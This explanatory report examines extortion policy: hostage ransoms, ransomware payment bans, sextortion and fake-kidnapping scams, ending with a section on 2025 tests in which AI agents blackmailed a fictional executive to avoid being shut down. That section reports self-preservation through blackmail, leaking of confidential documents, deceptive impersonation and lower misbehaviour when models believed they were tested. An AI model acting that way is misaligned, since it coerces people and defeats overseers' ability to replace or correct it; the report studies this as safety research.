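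The review also set up a Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell to coordinate agencies, and gave families an official to deal with. Foley's mother, Diane, told PBS's *Why U.S. policy toward negotiating with terrorists may be risking Americans' lives* that her son might have been saved if someone had engaged with his captors to find out what they wanted. She said no one had engaged with them at all.

It is hard to tell whether the changes helped hostages. The Fusion Cell said it had overseen about 100 releases by the end of 2016, a quarter of them from terrorist groups, but gave no details. New America could identify six Americans released after the review, none of them held by jihadists. There is also no good evidence that telling families they could pay led to more kidnappings. Two years later, Jenkins said only that terrorists were still kidnapping Americans and that most victims came home, as before.

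Other countries have not settled on a single rule either. In 2014 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms, but it did not expressly prohibit paying them, and some states continued to pay.

### Why a promise to refuse is hard to keep

A kidnapper's decision can go into a simple condition like the victim's. Let q be the chance that someone makes a concession, G its value to the kidnapper, B whatever he gains even if nobody concedes, such as publicity, and C his expected costs, including the risk of capture. Kidnapping is worthwhile for him if

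q × G + B > C

Suppose a concession is worth $2 million to a kidnapper, his expected costs are $200,000, and publicity is worth nothing to him. He will kidnap if he thinks the chance of a concession is above 10%. With these invented values, a government that refused nine times out of ten would be on the edge of deterring him. In the data that Brandt and colleagues used, someone made a concession in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, even in the stricter period after 2001.

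If publicity alone is worth more to a kidnapper than his expected costs of $200,000, refusing concessions won't deter him. This applies to kidnappers who want attention or want to murder an American on camera. Better policing works on them as well as on kidnappers who want concessions, because it raises the expected costs. If those costs doubled to $400,000, a kidnapper who wants a concession would need a 20% chance of getting one for the kidnapping to be worthwhile.

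Deterrence depends on the kidnapper's own estimate of q, which includes payments from anyone. He may never have heard of the government's policy, or may expect the family to pay. He may also think the government is bluffing, and he has some reason to. Before a kidnapping, a government can gain by convincing everyone that it will never pay. Once he has a hostage, it is too late to deter him, and the government faces a ransom it can easily afford and a citizen who may die, while the future victims whom a refusal might protect are still unknown.

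President Ronald Reagan publicly ruled out concessions to terrorists in 1985. His administration then secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing Americans held by Iranian-backed groups in Lebanon. The groups released some hostages but also took more, which Jenkins says gave them a "bank account" of people to trade. The administration hid the deal from American voters for a time, but the people receiving the arms knew about it. Hiding a concession therefore does little to protect a government's reputation with the kidnappers who won it.

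Public exceptions can also weaken the commitment. The United States exchanged Taliban prisoners for the captured soldier Bowe Bergdahl, and in 2022 it freed the arms dealer Viktor Bout for the basketball player Brittney Griner, whom Russia had detained. American officials can distinguish these exchanges with a wartime enemy and a foreign government from concessions to terrorists, but a kidnapper may notice only that the United States gave up prisoners to get its citizens back.

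Under Italy's law, the family could no longer decide whether to pay, but the state could still be tempted to make a deal. In a debate published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, a speaker accused the state of punishing people who broke the freeze while bargaining with the criminals itself. The speaker alleged that officials had made secret deals for the release of three hostages, Soffiantini, Melis and Sgarella, and passed them off as victories for the state. If this was true, kidnappers had little reason to fear the freeze, because they could hope for a deal with the state even when they could not get the family's money.

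## Bans and reporting rules for ransomware payments

The United Kingdom plans to ban hospitals, councils, schools and infrastructure companies from paying ransomware gangs. The government announced the ban on 3 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. Some other governments already restrict payments or require victims to report them.

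### Rules already in force

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it forbids or requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2021 | State agencies and local government | No paying, or communicating with, an attacker who has encrypted data | Victims must consult the state's IT department |
| Florida, 2022 | State agencies, counties and municipalities | No paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand | Victims must report an attack within 12 hours |
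| US sanctions | American people and companies | No payments to people or groups on the sanctions list | Civil penalties, even for payers who did not know |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2023 | Governments that joined the statement | No ransoms from central government funds | None |
| Australia, May 2025 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and operators of critical infrastructure | Report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it | Civil penalties for not reporting |

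Florida's law would now forbid a payment like the one Lake City made in 2019. It also covers money demanded to prevent the publication of data. North Carolina's law applies to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, so a gang that only steals data may fall outside the ban. North Carolina also forbids its public bodies to talk to the attacker, so they cannot stall for time while they find out what they can restore.

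The Counter Ransomware Initiative, a forum of governments set up in 2021, issued a statement in 2023 that no central government funds should go to ransoms. *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), the Home Office consultation paper that began the British plan, describes it as the first statement to confirm this. The statement is not binding and doesn't cover companies. In 2024, 40 members and eight insurance bodies endorsed guidance that victims should check their backups and take expert advice before deciding to pay.

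Sanctions work differently, because they forbid payments to particular criminals instead of payments by particular victims. A victim often can't tell who is behind an attack. The American authorities can still penalise a victim for unknowingly paying a sanctioned group, though they treat a prompt and full report to the police as a strong reason for leniency. The Russian group Evil Corp exploited this uncertainty. The United States sanctioned its leader and several other members in 2019, and the Home Office says this made it harder for the group to get victims to pay. Some members then switched from their own ransomware to other gangs' programs, such as LockBit's, so the name on the ransom note gave victims no reason to suspect Evil Corp.

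British law also forbids payments to sanctioned criminals. The government has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but enforcement against payers has barely begun. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

Australia lets companies pay ransoms as long as they report the payments. Only victims who pay have to report, so the reports can show the number and size of declared payments but not the share of victims who pay.

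### How the British plan changed

The Home Office made three proposals in January 2025 and published the responses that July in *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025).

| Proposal | January 2025 | Respondents' views | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on paying | All public bodies, and regulated owners and operators of critical infrastructure | 72% for, 23% against | Going ahead |
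| Notice before paying | Victims outside the ban would have to tell the government first | 47% for, 44% against, if it covered everyone else | Missing from the announcement |
| Reporting of attacks | A first report within 72 hours and a fuller one within 28 days | 63% for making everyone report | Medium and large organisations only |

The percentages come from 233 people and organisations who chose to respond, so they don't represent the public or British business. Organisations supported the ban less than individuals did (65% compared with 81%). The gap was wider for advance notice, which 36% of organisations and 64% of individuals supported. But respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, whom the ban would bind, supported the ban more than other respondents did (82% compared with 69%).

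Under the dropped proposal, a victim who wanted to pay would have reported this to the government, which would have offered advice and discussed alternatives. Officials could have blocked the payment if it would break sanctions or the laws on terrorist finance. Otherwise the victim could have paid, but without official approval. Companies worried about how long a decision would take while their systems were down.

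According to Martin, victims outside the ban will now have to report a payment only after making it. This is easier for victims, but it removes most of the scheme's power to influence whether they pay. A compulsory conversation with officials before paying might have delayed victims by a few days, which a negotiator interviewed by MacColl and colleagues said makes them less likely to pay. It might also have let officials catch some payments to sanctioned groups before the money was sent.

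Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, relays a BBC report that the UK ban will also cover demands over stolen data alone, and that organisations that break it will face sanctions including fines. In July 2025 the government was still undecided about penalties. Of the respondents, who could choose both options, 44% thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties were.

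### Whether a ban would remove the reward

The government's main argument is that gangs will stop attacking organisations that never pay. It points to LockBit, whose affiliates (criminals who use the gang's software in return for a share of the ransom) often earned nothing after the police takedown in 2024, even though they had put a lot into preparing attacks. This is reasonable evidence that ransomware can be unprofitable. But it was the police who disrupted LockBit, and affiliates of a ruined gang can join another.

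A ban could also help a victim in the negotiation. As Schelling explained in his work on commitment, being unable to give in can be an advantage, because an extorter gains nothing by threatening someone who can't comply. The Home Office describes the ban as a "public and binding commitment", whereas a victim's own announcement that it won't pay isn't binding. In a 2024 survey, almost half of British businesses said they had a policy against paying ransoms, but a company can abandon its policy on the day of an attack.

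The penalty determines how binding the commitment is. In the payment condition, the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is part of K, the other costs of paying. The invented company from the first section could sensibly pay up to $2.4 million to unlock its systems. If the expected fine is $3 million, it shouldn't pay any ransom. If the expected fine is only $1 million, the company would still pay up to $1.4 million, so a well-informed gang would lower its price and collect. A weak ban therefore works something like a tax on ransoms. Fines may be especially weak for public bodies, since taxpayers fund both a public hospital and the government that fines it. The consultation also raised the possibility of barring people from company boards, which would penalize the decision-makers directly.

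Many experts doubt that gangs will consider the ban when they choose whom to attack. In early 2025, RUSI held a workshop for 38 people, mostly senior figures from infrastructure companies, insurers, law firms and incident-response firms, along with officials. Zorz reports that some participants expected little reduction in attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target Britain.

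Critics worry that banning some victims from paying will push gangs towards others. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) rates this risk as low because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if gangs care too little about who the victim is to switch to private companies, it's hard to see why they would leave hospitals alone. The ban can deter attacks on the protected organisations only to the extent that gangs choose their targets, and to that extent it may also displace attacks.

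Part of the argument may still hold. A gang may break in wherever it can and then decide which victims are worth more work. If it got into a council's network and knew the council couldn't pay, it might not spend days looking for the backups, which would spare the council some damage.

But a ban can only deter a gang that knows who is covered. Hospitals and schools are easy to recognise, but the government told the BBC that, for security reasons, it would not publish a list of the infrastructure companies covered. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying.

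Suppose a gang breaks into 100 British companies, 20 of which are on a secret list of companies barred from paying. Without the ban, a quarter of each group would have paid £400,000 each, and the gang would have earned £10 million, or £100,000 per break-in. If all 20 obey the ban, it earns £8 million, or £80,000 per break-in. Every British company becomes a slightly less attractive target, including the ones that can still pay, but the barred companies are no safer than the rest and have lost the option of paying.

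The effect on the gangs' worldwide income would be smaller still. Participants in RUSI's workshop thought British victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the global total. If they make up 5% and the ban covers a fifth of them, it would remove about 1% of the gangs' income, assuming the barred victims would have paid as often and as much as others. Even that may be too high, since British government departments already have a policy of not paying, and in the Dutch case files only one of 12 government victims paid. Other countries would have to adopt similar bans to reduce the gangs' income by much.

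### Hospitals and failing companies

People are most troubled by the objection that a payment ban might leave a hospital unable to buy back the systems it needs to treat patients. In June 2024 ransomware attackers hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service. By late September two London hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that authorities linked one patient's death to a delayed blood test result.

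Those figures show how much harm an attack on a health service can do, but not how much of it a payment would have prevented. A decryption key doesn't restore systems at once, so paying helps patients only if the hospital recovers sooner with a key than without one. If a hospital has no working backups, a key could speed up recovery by weeks, and the argument against a ban is then very strong.

A ransomware attack can put a private company out of business. KNP Logistics blamed one for its insolvency in 2023, which cost more than 700 jobs. This risk is mainly an objection to a complete ban, because most companies would remain free to pay under the British plan. The Home Office considered a complete ban and found little support for it in industry, where people broadly agreed that victims should be able to pay as a last resort. In the later consultation, a quarter of respondents wanted a ban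 that applied to everyone.

The Home Office replies that paying brings little benefit anyway. It cites industry research from 2023 in which attacks cost victims an average of $5.06 million if they paid, not counting the ransom, and $5.17 million if they refused, a difference of about 2%. But victims who pay tend to be in worse trouble, such as the Dutch victims whose backups had failed. If payers started out with greater damage and ended up with roughly equal costs, paying may have helped them a good deal.

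### Hidden payments and a second threat

A victim who thinks it must pay to survive may break the law and keep quiet. The Home Office accepts that its rules could push some payments underground or towards disreputable brokers, though it expects reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse them. Some respondents to the consultation warned that penalties would also discourage victims from reporting attacks. The police would then lose information about the gangs, and victims would go without expert help.

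If a ransom payment is illegal, the gang can also threaten to reveal it. Suppose a council secretly pays £200,000 and would be fined £500,000 if anyone found out. The gang has proof of the payment and may be in Russia, where it has little to fear from the British police. It can demand more money for its silence, and paying would not stop it from making the same demand again. If exposure is 90% likely when the council refuses and 60% likely when it pays, paying cuts the expected fine by £150,000, so the council could sensibly pay up to another £150,000.

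Gangs already consider the law when they set their terms. The Home Office notes that they mention how much Britain's data protection regulator can fine victims, and it expects them to adjust their deadlines to fit any reporting rule. Gangs may also expose a payment accidentally, as when Silent Ransom Group's leaked chats identified victims who had paid for secrecy.

A council that foresees the second demand has another reason not to make the first payment. This helps the ban only if people think ahead during an emergency. Leniency for councils that confess would help those that paid without thinking ahead. If a council could report itself and pay a fine of only £100,000, buying the gang's silence would make no sense at any price, because the council would still face a 60% chance of the full fine, an average cost of £300,000. But leniency also makes the original payment cheaper. A government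 therefore has to choose between a harsh penalty, which deters more payments, and a mild one, which gives the gang less leverage over those who pay anyway.

Negotiators from the security company Sygnia told TechRepublic that a ban could also make some attackers more aggressive or more personal in their threats. They pointed out that some attackers want to steal data or cause disruption for political reasons, so losing the ransom wouldn't stop them.

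### Exemptions and help with recovery

To protect patients, a ban could let hospitals pay when lives are at risk. Among respondents to the consultation, 43% favoured exemptions and 40% opposed them. Supporters mostly cited threats to life, critical services or national security, and one suggested requiring a senior official to approve each payment.

However, an exemption that lets a hospital pay only when patients are in danger gives gangs a reason to endanger patients. A strict approval process might weaken this incentive by making payment unlikely even then, but would not remove it. Without an exemption, the law would punish a hospital for paying to save its patients. Colombia's Constitutional Court refused to allow a similar punishment for hostages' families. The December 2026 announcement mentions no exemptions and describes the rule for infrastructure companies as an outright ban.

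Victims would face this dilemma less often if they could recover more easily. A hospital that can restore its systems in a day has little reason to pay, even where paying is legal. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of companies, officials and researchers convened by the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, could not agree on a ban in 2021 but recommended a fund to support victims who refuse to pay. In 2024 it set out 16 milestones that governments should reach before prohibiting payments, covering preparation, deterrence, action against the gangs and help for victims.

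British respondents had similar priorities. When asked what would help organisations obey the ban, 79% chose tailored support after an attack. Many of those who expected to need more guidance also wanted money, for instance to replace old computer systems.

Alongside the ban, the government has promised £90 million to give small and medium-sized businesses access to services from the National Cyber Security Centre, though most of these businesses would still be allowed to pay ransoms. The latest Budget also allocated £154 million to the country's cyber defences, including £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents. The announcement doesn't set aside a sum for rebuilding the systems of a hospital or council that has obeyed the ban. Redcar and Cleveland council estimated its losses from a 2020 attack at £8.7 million, so ten similar attacks would cost about £90 million.

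The Task Force's order of events makes particular sense for hospitals.

### Telling whether a ban has worked

The Home Office admits that it may be unable to measure a fall in payments, because many victims don't report attacks and nobody has a reliable figure for payments today. Counting attacks isn't much easier. British organisations reported 132 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2022, 511 in the second quarter of 2023 and 211 in the third. These numbers changed this much without any change in the law, so they could easily halve after a ban for unrelated reasons.

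The British plan also makes reporting compulsory for medium and large organisations, so the number of reported attacks could rise even if gangs were attacking less. Starting the reporting rule a year or two before the ban would give researchers a baseline. They could then compare public bodies with private companies of similar size and security. If attacks on both fell equally, the ban probably wasn't the reason, unless the gangs couldn't tell the two apart.

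Researchers studying the bans in North Carolina and Florida need to compare public bodies there with those in states that still allow payment. A drop in declared payments wouldn't be enough to show that a ban works, because a public body that has paid illegally won't declare it. Days of lost service would be a better measure of whether residents benefit, since a ban could reduce payments and still leave a town without its computers for longer.

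## Threats against private individuals

When a company or council receives a ransom demand, managers usually have to approve any payment, and lawyers and a negotiator often advise them. A person who receives a threat on their phone may have to decide alone. The demand may be small enough to meet within minutes, and the victim may be too ashamed to ask anyone for advice.

The main example is sextortion, in which someone threatens to share an intimate image of the victim. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, separates demands for money from demands for sexual acts or more images. Many victims give the extorter something other than money, so counting only payments misses much of the compliance.

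### How common the threats are

*Sextortion* (2024), a study by Henry and Google's Rebecca Umbach, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries. After weighting, 14.5% said someone had threatened to share intimate images of them, and 4.8% said they had made such a threat. The first figure may include threats made without a demand, such as those made in revenge, which would not be extortion.

Two surveys of young people also asked how victims responded. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 from online panels and asked whether anyone had ever "demanded something from you (eg money or photos)" and threatened to share an intimate image if they refused. 220 (11.3%) said yes. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, of whom 285 had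 experienced sexual extortion before they turned 18.

Both figures are well above the 3.5% to 5% given for people extorted before adulthood in *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, a 2024 analysis by Thorn and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The crime has probably become more common, but the surveys also differ in how they define it and recruit people.

Reports to the authorities are rising too. NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of sexual extortion for money in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). Most came from technology companies, so the increase partly depends on what those companies detect and report.

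### What extorters demanded and what victims gave

In the Australian survey, 20% of victims gave the extorter something. The American survey has no equivalent figure. Its question, "did you do any of the following in response?", listed actions such as sending images, paying and self-harm. At most 57% of victims had done something on the list, but some of those actions were not compliance. For example, 15% had hurt themselves, but only 9% said the extorter had demanded self-harm.

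Comparing each demand with the matching response is more useful. For each thing demanded, the last column below divides the share of victims who gave it by the share who faced a demand for it. This is only a rough compliance rate, because the calculation assumes that nobody gave anything the extorter had not demanded.

| Demand | Faced it | Gave it | Rough compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: more intimate images | 43.6% | 15.5% | 36% |
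| Australia: money, gift cards or other valuables | 50.5% | 9.1% | 18% |
| US: more sexual images | 39% | 18% | 46% |
| US: money | 22% | 7% | 32% |
| US: stay in or return to a relationship | 25% | 14% | 56% |
| US: meet in person | 31% | 14% | 45% |

In both countries, victims gave in to demands for images more often than to demands for money, perhaps because teenagers have little money or can't send it without a parent noticing. A new image gives the extorter more to threaten with. In the payment condition, this raises L, the loss if the harm occurs, so the victim has more reason to comply the next time.

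The demands differed by sex. In Australia, 79% of male victims and 34% of female victims faced a demand for something of financial value, while 18% of male victims and 60% of female victims faced a demand for more images. Men and women were about equally likely to comply.

The sums were usually small. Of the 20 Australians who sent something of financial value, 13 sent A$50 worth or less. Older victims can lose much more. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 submissions about sexual extortion to the Internet Crime Complaint Center. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and reported losing $1.3 million, or about $115 per submission. People over 60 made 6,121 and lost $14.9 million, or about $2,400 each. These averages include people who lost nothing, so they don't show how many paid.

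### What happened after the threat

Most of the American victims did not know of any threat the extorter had carried out. Thorn asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had done what they threatened "or harmed you in some other way", and 17% said yes. The figure was 33% among victims who knew the extorter offline, often as a current or former partner, and 8% among those who knew the extorter only online.

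The 8% figure includes both victims who complied and victims who refused. About 47% of those extorted by someone they knew only online had taken none of the actions on Thorn's list of responses. Even if every threat that was carried out had been against someone in this group, their risk would have been about 17%. The true risk could be higher, because some victims may not know that an extorter has shared their image. Still, a victim who thinks exposure is nearly certain is probably overestimating p1, the chance of harm after a refusal.

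Victims who knew the extorter offline complied more with some demands than other victims did. About a third of each group faced a demand to meet in person, but 27% of the first group did meet, compared with 8% of the second. A classmate or former partner can make a more credible threat, though some of these victims would have met the person even without a threat.

A small demand can look worth meeting even when the threat is weak. Suppose a victim would give $1,000 to avoid exposure and thinks that paying lowers the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 to the victim, so a demand for $50 satisfies the payment condition. But if paying leads to two more demands for $50 and the victim meets them, the total is $150, which is more than the reduction was worth. The case against paying a small sum therefore depends heavily on how often extorters come back.

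Nobody seems to have measured well whether complying stops the extortion. NCMEC says cooperating or paying "rarely stops blackmail" but gives no figure. Wolbers and colleagues found that 32% of victims had experienced more than one incident, but they did not separate victims who had complied from those who had not, and the later incidents may have involved different perpetrators. Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography campaign group, describes an older survey in which nearly two in three victims complied in the hope that the extorter would go away, which is weak evidence about whether complying worked.

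The threat can do serious harm even if the extorter never shares anything. *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found effects ranging from anxiety and shame to self-harm and suicide. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says the organisation knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after being targeted for money. The true number may be higher.

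### Haste and silence

Among the Australian victims, 46% received the first threat less than a day after first contact with the extorter, and 55% received threats at least daily. These victims often had to decide whether to comply while threats were still arriving, with nobody to tell them the extorter might be bluffing.

The FBI says shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help. In Thorn's survey, 23% had told a parent or other trusted relative, 17% had told friends they knew offline, and 14% had gone to the police. Thorn also says that 16% never told anyone, but this figure is too low because it counts only victims who took no action or ignored the threat, and leaves out those who blocked the extorter without telling anyone. Only 47% of victims sought help offline, so the share who told nobody could be close to half.

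An Australian survey that covered more than extortion supports the same conclusion. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,894 adolescents about sexual images shared without consent and sexual requests from adults online. Of the 288 victims, 35% had told no other person. (The paper's conclusion says more than two in five, which doesn't match its results.) Among those who had told someone or something, 19% had told an AI chatbot and 13% had told an authority such as a teacher or the police. The margins of error overlap, so victims may not be more likely to tell a chatbot than an authority.

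A victim's silence helps the extorter. Thorn found that 30% of victims faced threats to get them into trouble with family, school or the police. Once a parent knows, the threat to tell that parent no longer works. The parent is also less frightened than the victim and can help decide what to do. How much telling a parent helps depends on how the parent reacts, and children know this. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) found that preteens had become less likely to tell someone or get support in person after an online sexual experience, often because they feared shame and judgement.

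### False kidnapping claims

In a false kidnapping, a stranger claims to be holding the victim's relative, who is actually safe. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals now support the claim with altered photos or videos of the supposed hostage. A kidnap negotiator would test the claim, but a frightened parent may not think to, and the extorter only needs to be believed until the money is sent.

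An extorter needs neither a credible reputation nor a real hostage, and can make money even if nearly every attempt fails. If each attempt costs $1 and each success brings in $2,000 (invented figures), the extorter breaks even by fooling one person in 2,000, so a claim that most people would see through can still be profitable. Schneier (2025) points out in *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams* that AI can fake images, video and audio, and one of his readers argued that success would depend on who received the message.

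The FBI's warning gives no loss figure, but the bureau's annual report lists more than $5 million in 2025 losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals use voice cloning to imitate a loved one in trouble. That total also covers other invented emergencies and leaves out victims who never reported the crime. We also can't calculate a payment rate from it, because nobody knows how many people received such a call and hung up.

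Checking the facts is enough to defeat a false kidnapping claim, but not sexual extortion over a fabricated image, because the victim already knows the image is fake and has to worry that classmates and relatives will believe it. In Thorn's survey, 13% of victims said the extorter had used AI to make a fake nude image of them, and 23% said the extorter had threatened to pass off someone else's picture as theirs.

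### Which responses have evidence behind them

To guard against false kidnapping calls, the FBI advises families to agree on a code word in advance. If a suspicious call comes, it advises people to stop and think, and to try to contact the relative before considering any payment. No trial shows how many payments this advice prevents. But the reasoning for contacting the relative is very strong, because a safe relative who answers the phone disproves the story. A code word is less certain to help, since a real hostage may be unable to speak and the person who gets the call may panic and forget to ask for it.

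Delay also makes sense in sexual extortion, though the main evidence for it is one negotiator's experience with ransomware victims. A teenager who waits alone with the threats may be in greater danger. NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay or comply, which lets them delay without facing the threats alone.

The surveys can't show how much telling someone helps. Thorn found that 58% of victims who knew the extorter offline sought offline support, compared with 40% of other victims, but the first group also saw more threats carried out. People in greater danger had more reason to seek help, so this doesn't mean that seeking help made things worse. A fair test would compare victims who faced similar threats.

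Helplines mostly publish how many people they reach. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. It also passed more than 53,000 urgent reports to the police, covering all forms of child sexual exploitation. Coffren (2025) told the US Senate on behalf of NCMEC that its systems had alerted staff to more than 1,400 potentially urgent reports a day in 2024, many of them involving newer crimes such as sexual extortion for money. These numbers show that demand for help is heavy and that some cases reach the police quickly, but they don't measure the more important outcomes of how many victims refused to comply as a result and how many lives the service saved.

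Services that block known images can weaken a threat to release them. NCMEC's Take It Down is for people whose image dates from before they turned 18. It computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the image and gives the hash to participating platforms, which can then detect and remove copies. Adults can use a similar service, StopNCII.org. If blocking works, refusing is less likely to lead to harm, so the victim has less reason to comply.

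In 2025 people asked Take It Down for help with more than 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC does not report how many copies the platforms blocked, and the platforms take part voluntarily. The service also needs a copy of the image or video, which a victim may not have if the extorter recorded it secretly or has only described a fake.

NCMEC does publish one result for a separate service, in which its staff locate images and notify companies about them. In 2025 it sent more than 172,000 notices, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. Removal at that speed can stop an image from circulating for years, but it is too slow to keep classmates from seeing it on the first day.

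## Tests in which AI models blackmail people

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and researchers at the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from shutting them down. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model worked as an AI agent, meaning it could take actions such as sending email with little human direction. Anthropic had described the same behaviour a month earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's risks and abilities released alongside it.

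### How the 2025 experiment worked

The researchers told each model that a company had bought it to handle email on its own. They also gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to the company's email archive (Salib 2025, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*).

The model could learn from the emails that the company was moving to a more global outlook, which conflicted with the model's goal. It could also learn that an executive called Kyle Johnson was going to wipe and replace it at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an extramarital affair. *Good Models, Bad Choices* notes that the scenario also discouraged milder responses, since the emails indicated that the decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds.

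Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle. In one run, Claude sent him a complete extortion demand, with a threat and a promise. It wrote that it would send details of the affair to several people, including the board, if he went ahead with the wipe. VentureBeat quotes the end of the message: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then judged whether each response was attempted blackmail. A text search also checked the email addresses and looked for threatening words. A response counted as blackmail only if it passed both checks.

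| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

People often repeat these figures as if they covered all 16 models. The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* claims that every model blackmailed more than 80% of the time, which isn't true even of the six in the table. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists much lower rates from adapted versions of the scenario: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3, and 1% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

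### What changed the models' behaviour

When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. But either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Models still blackmailed Kyle when the emails said the replacement would share their goals and perform better. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities.

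A different scenario gives the clearest results for a goal conflict without any threat of replacement. In it, an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential documents. All 16 models leaked them at least occasionally. According to Salib, the rate ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. Leaking isn't extortion, though, because it involves no demand.

The researchers also tried instructing the model not to jeopardise human safety or use people's private affairs as leverage. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, but the model still broke an explicit rule in over a third of runs. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training, and that the test had left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second model checking the agent's emails.

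In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This difference doesn't prove that believing in the scenario caused the blackmail, because the researchers sorted the runs by what Claude wrote instead of assigning the belief at random.

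Some of the harmful behaviour the researchers saw was not blackmail. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and emailed Kyle's wife about the affair, claiming that company policy required it to notify her. The model demanded nothing from Kyle, and it lost most of its leverage over him once his wife knew.

### Objections to the test

The most common objection is that the researchers left the models almost no option but blackmail. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes their admission that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They expected a model in a real company to have more alternatives, such as raising an objection.

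Later experiments suggest that models blackmail far less when they can take their concerns to an outside channel. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when ten models had such a channel. However, Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information coercively even without a goal conflict or imminent threat, which no model had done in the original control runs.

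Hryszko also ran a simplified version of the scenario 200 times per model. The models had a single chance to respond, and the emails included a sympathetic message from an employee who was uncomfortable about the replacement. Claude Opus 4 responded coercively in 2% of runs, GPT-4o in none, Grok-4 in 5.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5%. These figures include sabotage, espionage and manipulation as well as blackmail. Developers may have changed their models since 2025, but much of the gap between 96% and 2% for Claude Opus 4 probably came from the details of the scenario. The 96% is therefore very weak evidence of how often an agent in a real office would try blackmail.

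Critics also argue that the models recognised the scenario as fiction and wrote the obvious next scene. The usual reply is that this makes the results more worrying, because models behave better when they suspect a test and so may behave worse in real use. But in Hryszko's results, coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19% when the prompt included statements that its colleagues had trusted it for 18 months and that nobody was testing it. The friendly wording may have outweighed the effect of thinking the situation was real.

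The researchers' better reply is that models from competing companies behaved similarly, so the problem wasn't a quirk of one company's training. They also avoided some of the heavy-handed prompting of earlier experiments, one of which told models that nothing mattered except their goal. And even if a model sends a threat because it thinks it is in a story, the threat will reach a real person if the email account is real.

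The researchers did not claim to have seen such behaviour outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral" to make the risk feel real. This doesn't make the results false, but a scenario chosen partly for its impact may not be typical.

### The training that reduced blackmail

Anthropic's later models score far better on the same test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests of this kind, and describes experiments on what had gone wrong and what fixed it.

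They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When Claude ran an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the critics who said the model was continuing a story were probably at least partly right.

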